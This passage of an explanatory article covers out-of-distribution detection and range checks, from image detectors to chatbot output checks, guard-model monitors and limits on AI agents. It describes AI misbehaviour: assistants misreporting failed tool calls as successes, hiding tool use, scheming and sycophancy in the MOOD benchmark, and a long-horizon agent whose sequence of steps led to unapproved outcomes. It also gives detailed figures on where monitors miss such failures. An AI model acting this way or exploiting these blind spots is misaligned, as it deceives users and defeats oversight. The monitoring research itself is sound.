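If unfamiliar images can have unusually high likelihoods, the detector could have an upper limit on likelihood as well as a lower one. This might work because samples rarely come from the region of highest density when data has many dimensions.

If a point's *d* coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance from the origin is the sum of *d* squares that each average 1. The squared distance is therefore close to *d*, and the distance is close to √*d*. With 3,072 coordinates, √*d* is 55.4, and nearly all samples are between 53 and 58 from the origin.

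The density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10<sup>667</sup> times the density 55.4 away. But the region near the origin is so much smaller than the region further out that samples almost never land there. The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set. Images of house numbers may resemble points near the origin, in that they have a high density under the model but lie outside the region where CIFAR-10 images occur.

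Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that whether a point is typical depends on the quantity used to judge it. The average of the 3,072 coordinates is also predictable, since it is almost always within 0.06 of zero. The origin is typical by this measure because its average is zero. A point whose coordinates are all 1 is at a typical distance from the origin (55.4), but its average is 55 standard deviations above zero. Its likelihood is also ordinary, so a detector with both an upper and a lower limit on likelihood would accept it.

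### Correcting the likelihood

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, describe several attempts to repair the likelihood score:

- A **likelihood ratio** compares the model with a second one trained on images to which the researchers added random noise. The second model is meant to capture general background statistics, so the ratio should reflect what is specific to the familiar images.
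- **Input complexity** compares the likelihood with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the image.
- **Likelihood regret** measures how much the likelihood would improve if the software refitted the model to that one image. It is slow because the refitting happens for every input.

Choi and colleagues tested likelihood ratios with a model trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of faces as the unfamiliar images. When they made the second model's training images by blurring instead of adding noise, the AUROC was 0.94 for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 0.46 at normal brightness and 0.004 at 1.8 times normal brightness. With random noise, the AUROC instead rose with brightness, from 0.01 for the darkest faces to 0.87 for the brightest. An AUROC near zero means that almost every face scored as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image. A team that tested only dark faces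 would have chosen blurring and missed almost all the bright faces.

The paper's own score, ROSE, estimates how much the model would have to change to fit the new input, without refitting it. Its AUROC was much more stable, staying between 0.77 and 0.98 at every brightness, though the comparison tested brightness changes on only one set of unfamiliar images.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much the likelihoods from several generative models differed. Their method divides each model's likelihood for an input by the sum over all the models, which gives weights *w* that add up to one. The score is 1/(sum of *w*²), and the detector flags inputs with low scores. If five models give the same likelihood, each weight is 0.2 and the score is 5. If one model has a weight of 0.96 and the other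 four have 0.01 each, the score is 1.08. Averaging the likelihoods instead can miss unfamiliar images, because all the models may give such an image a high likelihood.

### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that these scores have a more basic problem, because none of them measures whether an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it did depends on the ratio

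*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*),

where the top is how likely the input would be among unfamiliar data and the bottom is how likely it is among familiar data. A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the bottom.

They illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −100 assigns a lower likelihood to higher values, so it flags only high ones and does better, with an AUROC of 0.92. If the unfamiliar data were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

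The same conflict appeared with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to the features of ImageNet photographs and found that detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they made the fit worse. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, which failed badly at detecting photographs of textures. It could often reconstruct those textures accurately from noisy versions even though it had never trained on them.

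#### Features that don't separate new from old

A classifier learns features that help distinguish its own classes, and these may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, which it had never been trained to tell from cats. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

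To test whether larger networks had the same problem, the researchers took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images. For each pairing of classifier and image set, they trained a second, linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled as such. They called it the oracle because a real detector wouldn't have those labels. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar images that it hadn't seen in training.

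Li and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. The oracle is a linear classifier, so its boundary is flat, and a curved boundary might do better. But a detector trained without the unfamiliar images has no obvious way to find such a boundary.

#### Distances swamped by irrelevant features

Even if some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs, a distance calculated from all the features can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 512 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one kind of unfamiliar input raises one of them by 5. Limits on that feature alone, set for a false alarm rate of 1%, would catch 99% of these inputs.

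The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 512 features. For familiar inputs the total averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. For the unfamiliar inputs the average is only 25 higher, so at the same false alarm rate the detector catches about 6% of them.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by reducing the features to a smaller set of combinations, chosen using the unfamiliar images. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations depended on the images to be detected. For one network, the combinations that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of the other two. A team that doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose the right combinations in advance.

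#### Uncertainty about a label mistaken for novelty

Scores based on logits are also poor at distinguishing ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a dog on a sofa might fit two ImageNet labels, so a classifier can be unsure about it even though the image is familiar. Li and colleagues compared photographs that people had given several labels with photographs of classes outside ImageNet. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

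The reverse mistake was also common. ImageNet classifiers were often very confident about photographs of striped textures, which aren't one of their classes, and the scores were close to chance at detecting them. In a smaller test, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence was nearly the same for dogs as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

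Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. The energy score and two other logit-based scores accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images.

### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

Li and colleagues also tested several ways of improving the detectors. One was to combine the Mahalanobis distance with maximum softmax probability, which helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Combining the scores can't help if the unfamiliar images look familiar in both the features and the logits.

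Larger models trained on more varied data usually did better, since they learn more features that might distinguish an unfamiliar input. But progress was slow on the hardest set, photographs similar to ImageNet's but from other classes. Even with the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on that set, and the best real detector did worse.

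Some large models improved suddenly on this set because they had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the supposedly unfamiliar photographs. Seeing such images in training is useful, but then the test no longer measures how well the model detects something new.

Ensemble methods train several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty about which model is right. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as the models train on more data of the familiar kind, and that with unlimited data it would disappear even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small experiment that represented uncertainty only in a classifier's last layer, they found that detection of unfamiliar inputs became worse as the training set grew. Disagreement is therefore different from novelty, but it could still be useful to a team with limited data.

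In outlier exposure, engineers train the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes for images from a collection of outliers. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar images but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or differently sourced images. This is a serious drawback if the team wants the classifier to classify a blurred photograph correctly rather than flag it.

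A classifier can instead have an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### What the detectors achieve

The detectors still catch many unfamiliar inputs, and newer scores have improved on the original baseline. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and 0.96 for separating digits from other handwritten characters.

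Liu and colleagues measured how many unfamiliar images a detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Using energy instead of maximum softmax probability as the score reduced the average share missed across six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%, without retraining the classifier. When they retrained the classifier to give outliers a high energy, the share fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

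Energy alone improved results less consistently than the average suggests. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. On the house-number images, energy had a slightly lower AUROC than maximum softmax probability but missed 36% of the images instead of 48%.

These results are compatible with the critique, because benchmarks measure how often a detector works on the unfamiliar images that researchers chose, while Li and colleagues show why good results on one set may not carry over to another. They also acknowledge that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on many varied classes generally helps.

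### Which detector suits which model

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied why the ranking of detectors changes so much from test to test. They compared 22 scores on four collections of images, using three training methods and two types of image network, the older convolutional network and the vision transformer. They sorted unfamiliar images into near, mid and far groups by how much they differed from the training images.

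For both types of network, scores based on probabilities were best at detecting wrong predictions on familiar images. With the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became more different. With the transformer, the best scores on unfamiliar images were mainly those computed by compressing the features and measuring what is lost.

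The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on ImageNet in earlier work, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that simply rescaling the features fixes much of the problem. In their ImageNet tests, the rescaled version was the best detector in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original. Rescaling still can't separate dogs from cats if their features overlap.

They then tried to predict which detectors would suit a new model without using any unfamiliar images. Their predictor used eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to bunch tightly around each class's average. They fitted it on one kind of convolutional network and used it to shortlist detectors for another kind.

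The table shows how much higher each choice's error was than that of the best of the 22 detectors, on a measure that averages over thresholds.

| Unfamiliar images | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlists reduced the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with always using the same detector. However, each shortlist contained about eight detectors, and the researchers scored it by its best one. This favours any shortlist over a single detector, so even random shortlists did better than the best fixed choice. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the predicted ones reduced the shortfall by 36% for near and mid images and 65% for far ones. A team using the method would also have to choose a detector from the shortlist without knowing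 which was best.

The predictions worked only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the vision transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about as well. In a study cited by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network and found that no detector was best for all of them. A team therefore can't rely on a detector's published ranking, even if its own network has the same design as the one tested.

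## Checks on generated text and on agents

A sentence has no natural minimum or maximum, so engineers can't set limits on it as they would on a demand forecast. A range check on text has to monitor a number calculated from the text, and it can catch only errors that change that number.

Suppose the invented city also runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about their bills. The cheaper night rate now starts at eleven in the evening instead of nine, but the chatbot learned from old documents. When a resident asks when the night rate starts, it replies, "It starts at nine."

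### Format, length and repetition

A format check tests whether an output has the structure that other software expects. Many systems ask a language model to return JSON, a text format for data with named fields, and compare the result with a schema. This catches a missing field or a word where a number should be.

Output in the correct format can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and returning them as JSON. GPT-5.4's output passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones, and only 46.9% of its responses were right in every field. In one error, the source supports "country music artist" but the output has "American country music artist", which is valid text in the right field.

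The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong if the expected value was "American" and penalised correct items in the wrong order, so some of these errors would do no harm. The researchers' company also had a model in the test, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. But the gap between valid and correct output appeared in all the leading models.

Some software forces a model to follow the schema as it generates text, so the format check always passes, just as a check that softmax probabilities sum to 1 always does.

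Other simple checks look at the surface of the text:

- **Length** limits catch empty replies and replies that run on for pages. Most wrong answers are of ordinary length.
- **Repetition** checks can measure the share of three-word sequences that have already appeared in the reply. "The rate is the rate is the rate is" contains seven such sequences, four of which are repeats. Song lyrics and tables can cause false alarms.
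- **Character** checks measure the share of characters from outside the expected alphabet. They catch a sudden switch to another script, as happened in 2025 when server faults affected Anthropic's Claude models. They also flag a correct translation into Thai, so the limit should depend on what the user asked for.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, so software can look up the probability of each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>,

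perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

Suppose each word of "It starts at nine" is one token, and the chatbot's model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product of these probabilities is 0.072, so the perplexity is 0.072<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 1.93. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from two equally likely options.

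The correct reply ends in "eleven", which the model gives a probability of only 0.02. The product falls to 0.0016 and the perplexity rises to 5. A check with a threshold of 4 would therefore flag the correct reply and accept the false one. This happens because perplexity measures how probable the wording is under the model, and this model gives the old time a higher probability.

An upper limit on perplexity is better at catching garbled text, such as strings of random characters. A reply that keeps repeating itself can have unusually low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict, so the check may need a lower limit as well.

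Averaging can also hide a single unlikely token. If every token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Replacing one of them with a token of probability 0.001 raises it only to 2.06, whereas the same change in a four-token reply would raise it to 9.5. A team could monitor the least likely token instead, but longer replies would cause more false alarms because they have more chances to include an unlikely token.

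### Disagreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, uses this to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form this is

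*H* = −[*q*<sub>1</sub> log *q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *q*<sub>*K*</sub> log *q*<sub>*K*</sub>],

where *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*K*</sub> are the shares of answers in each of the *K* groups. The check flags high values.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once as the capital of Canada. These shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.04, using natural logarithms. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates an entropy of 0.50 when four answers out of five agree. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero.

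According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method detects confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on seven datasets and four language models. The sampled answers all fell into one group for between 39% of hallucinations (on a set of ambiguous questions) and 99% (on summaries of financial texts). Unless the check flags every unanimous answer, it can therefore catch at most 61% of hallucinations on the first dataset and 1% on the second. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, close to chance on several datasets.

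Pawar and colleagues also tested a score that measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into groups. With GPT-5.4, it raised the AUROC on financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75, possibly because the grouping step had treated answers as unanimous when they differed only in a name or a figure.

A score based on token probabilities did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets with GPT-5.4, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. But it too missed confident errors. Among questions with unanimous answers, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, were scored as more certain than the median correct answer. The datasets had at most 200 examples each and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the study doesn't establish which method is best.

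Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation, since Pawar and colleagues normally sampled ten answers per question. Long replies take even more. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* recommends splitting a long reply into single facts and testing each one separately, because the entropy of the whole reply doesn't show which claim is false.

### A false reply that passes every check

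The city could add two more checks. One converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the embeddings of past acceptable replies. This would catch a poem about the sea, but it could miss a wrong hour, because a reply with the wrong hour has nearly the same embedding as one with the right hour.

The other check uses a guard model, a separate classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt or reply is harmful. The check flags anything above a threshold. A guard model can detect a threat or instructions for a crime even when the wording is ordinary, which surface checks can't do. But it would normally pass a polite reply about electricity prices.

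The table shows how "It starts at nine" might score. The limits, the distance and the guard model's score are invented, and the entropy is for a chatbot that gives the same hour each time.

| Monitored quantity | Expected range | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields present | all | all |
| Length | 1 to 300 words | 4 words |
| Repeated three-word sequences | at most 20% | 0% |
| Characters outside the Latin alphabet | at most 5% | 0% |
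| Perplexity | 1.2 to 20 | 1.93 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | at most 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from past replies | at most 12 | 4 |
| Guard model's probability of harm | at most 0.5 | 0.01 |

The reply passes all eight checks, but a resident who believes it will run the washing machine at the expensive rate. Comparing the reply with the current price list would catch the error, but that requires knowing the right answer.

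### Statistics over many replies

Some changes are too small to notice in a single reply but show up in a daily count. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and normally refuses 2% of them. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is 14, so three-sigma limits are 158 and 242 refusals. An update that raises the refusal rate to 3% produces about 300 refusals a day, and the check flags it on the first day. With only 100 questions a day, the same update would raise the average count from two to three, and the check would usually miss it.

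A total can also hide changes that cancel out. If an update makes the chatbot refuse 100 more harmless questions and 100 fewer harmful ones, the number of refusals stays at 200. Even when the check flags a day, it doesn't identify which replies were wrong.

Word counts can reveal a change that nobody would have thought to call a failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. A single mention could be charming, but the company found that the word "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies after GPT-5.1 came out than before.

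No automatic limit caught this. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. A team could instead monitor every common word, but so many checks would produce many false alarms.

Dividing the replies into groups makes this kind of change easier to find. OpenAI reports that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. Northeastern Global News (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that mentions within that setting rose 3,881.4%, or roughly fortyfold, between December and March. If the setting had started at the same rate as all the others, and the others had not changed, this rise would only have doubled the overall rate.

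### The MOOD benchmark

Guard models learn from examples of harm, so a team needs to know how well they recognise kinds of harm missing from those examples. This is difficult to test on existing guard models because their developers trained them on huge safety datasets. Even if researchers found several new kinds of failure, developers would probably train the next models on them.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has about 85,000 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. These leave out seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests:

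- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with a harmful request because of how the user has disguised or framed it.
- **False claims about tools:** the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks, or says that an operation succeeded when it failed.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant takes an action the user didn't ask for, such as sending their data to someone else, and doesn't mention it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security flaw.
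- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful hidden plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth, a milder form of which appeared in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.
- **Controlling replies:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards actions that will harm them.

To check that these failures were missing from the training data, the researchers had a language model search a sample of the data for them. It found matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the labelled conversations, which the researchers attribute mostly to mistakes by that model. The highest figure was for controlling replies, which were also the easiest for the guard model to catch, so they may have been more familiar to it than the other kinds. The general text originally used to train the underlying language models probably also described many of these failures.

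The researchers had 2,160 ordinary safe conversations for testing and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, or about 22.

They then tried four ways of detecting unfamiliar conversations:

- An ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their scores.
- The perplexity of the whole conversation, according to a model trained on safe conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations and those for safe training conversations.
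- A general-purpose model that the researchers asked how certain it was that the conversation was acceptable.

The researchers combined a detector with the guard model by multiplying the detector's score by a weight and adding the result to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on known kinds of harm, and never used the withheld failures to tune it. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

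| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
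| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the known kinds of harm. For the seven withheld kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, so even the best combination missed about 61% of new failures.

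The gain is real, since neither the guard model nor the detectors had seen examples of these failures, and achieving it required no new labelled data. But it came almost entirely from four kinds of failure that the guard model already caught fairly often. The combined monitor caught at least half of the failures of each of these kinds and almost none of the other three, so the average doesn't describe its performance on any one kind well.

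The ensemble had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Asking a general-purpose model about its certainty raised the guard model's average recall to 41.2%.

#### Why some failures looked normal

In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist of workout songs. The tool returns an error, but the assistant reports that the playlist is ready. The report would have been fine if the call had worked. In the guard model's training data, function calls always succeeded and had the label "safe", so the model had learned to treat them as harmless.

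Perplexity worked poorly on these conversations because few of their tokens were unusual, and averaging diluted the effect of those few on the score. Flattery affects the wording of a whole reply, so many tokens contributed to the score.

The Mahalanobis distance raised recall most, in relative terms, for failures whose activations lay far from those of familiar conversations. The activations for familiar conversations fell mainly along a line from safe to unsafe. Activations for sycophantic and controlling replies also lay along this line, so the distance was less useful for distinguishing them. Checking length and reading difficulty wouldn't have helped much, because the test and training conversations overlapped heavily on both.

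#### Model size, thresholds and training data

Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors to a guard model can achieve as much as using a guard model 20 times larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors. This didn't hold for the Gemma 2 family, where the smallest model with both detectors had an average recall of 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard model alone.

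The benefit also depended on the allowed false alarm rate. At 2%, the best combination raised the average recall of the Gemma 2 9B guard model from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, recall rose only from 33.7% to 36.0%. Large services, which can tolerate only very low false alarm rates, may therefore gain the least.

Training on more kinds of failure may help more than adding detectors. In another experiment, the researchers trained guard models on six of the seven withheld kinds and tested them on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised average recall on the missing kind from 31% to 52%. Part of the improvement came from two similar kinds of tool deception, because training on one helps with the other. Without those two kinds, the average was 58%, not far above the 54% that the two detectors achieved without new training examples. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

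The researchers concluded that variety in the training data doesn't reliably help. They compared each of these guard models with six others, each trained on one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. On most kinds of failure, the single model did about as well as the six together. The comparison favors the six, because monitors with a false alarm rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

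#### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An unfamiliar conversation can be safe, so Feng and colleagues tested the checks on 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. A service that blocked every flagged reply would have been almost useless to Swahili speakers, even though its false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was 1%.

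Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, still far above the intended 1%, without lowering average recall on unsafe conversations. This fix needs few examples, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. The team must repeat that work for every other unfamiliar language or topic.

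### Limits on what an agent does

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running commands and sending emails. A check can examine each action before it happens, and actions are often easier to limit than prose.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that developers using its toolkit for building agents can let some tools run without asking permission, block others, and restrict a tool's arguments, for instance by approving only commands that start with a certain program's name. A tool that is neither approved nor blocked remains available but needs permission. Developers can also write their own code to inspect or block a call before it runs. If the software refuses a call, the model usually tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't continue.

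The toolkit can also cap the number of tool-use steps in a run and the run's cost. Both caps are range checks with an upper limit, but neither is set by default. Anthropic recommends a spending limit for agents in production, because open-ended tasks can run for a long time.

People who must approve each action tend to stop paying attention, as they do with an alarm that goes off too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users of its coding agent stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. The 3% doesn't prove carelessness, because most single actions may be fine. But the company also found that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let commands run without approval, and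 most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that judges each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may still allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones. A summary by gu-log (2026) gives the results of the company's own tests:

| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
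| False alarm rate, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more harmful actions. A low false alarm rate matters especially for agents because one task can involve many actions. If false alarms are independent, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.4%, and is almost certain to have one at 8.5%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

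According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the software also counts the actions it blocks and returns the decision to a person after three in a row or 20 in total.

### When each step is acceptable

Limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up over a sequence. Suppose the city gives an agent access to its billing system and limits each refund to €100. The agent issues an €80 refund and the money goes out, but a fault in the payment system returns an error. The agent keeps trying and makes 40 refunds in all. Every refund is within the limit, but the customer receives €3,200. A cap on the total refunded per customer or on the number of steps would have stopped this early.

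Checks on totals miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the same agent is allowed to read customer records and to email contractors. While arranging a meter repair, it sends a contractor the records of every customer on the street. Neither the number of steps nor the cost is unusual. A rule against emailing contractors after reading customer records would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending the one address the contractor needs.

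OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used internally for very long tasks, whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

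OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used earlier incidents to develop the safeguards, so the test gives little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. The company does not report recall or a false alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

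A monitor that reads the whole sequence can still miss the problem. *TRACE* (2026) notes that evidence of harm can be sparse, appear late or be diluted by harmless material, much as one surprising token barely changes the perplexity of a long reply. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) proposes judging each sequence against the task the user assigned, to catch an agent that gradually expands its role or rewrites its goal. The paper warns that an overly cautious monitor could interrupt legitimate expert work.

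How safe an agent appears also depends on whether violations are counted per step or per run. If 0.1% of steps break a rule and the violations are independent, about 18% of runs with 200 steps contain at least one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both rates, along with the worst outcomes, because a good average can hide a rare catastrophic sequence. It also recommends recording how many steps pass before the first violation, to distinguish an agent that fails immediately from one that fails only later in a run.

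## Why new kinds of failure can stay within range

The chatbot that gave the old starting hour, the agent that emailed a whole street's records and the stuck temperature feed all passed checks that worked as designed. A general argument suggests that some failures nobody has foreseen will do the same:

1. A range check flags a failure only if the failure moves a monitored quantity past a limit.
2. People choose the quantities and the limits from what they already know.
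3. Some unforeseen failures move none of those quantities far enough.

So some novel failures pass every check, and data on normal operation alone can't show how many.

Almost by definition, a failure has to push the output past a limit to raise a flag, except in lucky cases where the output would have been out of range anyway. The other two claims are open to objections, but the stuck feed fits them well. The engineers monitored the size of the forecast because they knew how much electricity the city had used in the past. The fault then lowered a forecast from about 740 MW to 610, still well above the lower limit of 470. Whether the check caught the fault depended on the hour. If the same error of 130 MW had occurred when the city was using 500 MW, the forecast would have been 370 and the check would have flagged it.

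Once the engineers know about the fault, they can easily write a check for temperature readings that match last week's. The check will catch the next stuck feed, but not a feed that delivers another town's readings. Most in-range failures would be detectable in some quantity, but someone needs a reason to monitor that quantity before the failure happens. Monitoring everything anyone can think of isn't practical, because false alarms add up across checks.

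Normal data can't show how many failures a range check will miss. Suppose two cities have identical records of a year of correct forecasts, and their engineers set the same limits and get the same false alarm rate. If every later failure in the first city is a unit error, the check has a recall of 100%, but if every failure in the second is a stuck feed on a mild-looking day, recall is zero. No calculation on the records could have predicted this difference, because they are the same.

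### Laws that hold for every failure

One objection is that a check can catch failures that engineers didn't anticipate. If the city's power lines can carry at most 1,100 MW, a forecast above that is wrong whatever caused it. If the model forecasts demand for each of six districts and for the whole city, the total must equal the sum of the districts, so checking the sum can catch a corrupted total or a district counted twice.

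This is a good objection if the argument is taken to mean that checks catch only failures somebody has listed. Checks can also use knowledge of what correct outputs must look like, which covers many failures at once.

But such laws exclude only impossible outputs, so a wrong forecast can pass if it is plausible. The stuck feed lowers the forecast for every district, and the total still equals their sum. In an hour when the city uses 740 MW, any forecast below 703 or above 777 is off by more than 5%. The lines can carry anything from 0 to 1,100 MW, and 93% of that range would be wrong for that hour. Engineers can add more laws to narrow the range, but laws that excluded every wrong forecast would amount to a formula for the right one, and the city wouldn't need the model.

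### Detectors that learn what is normal

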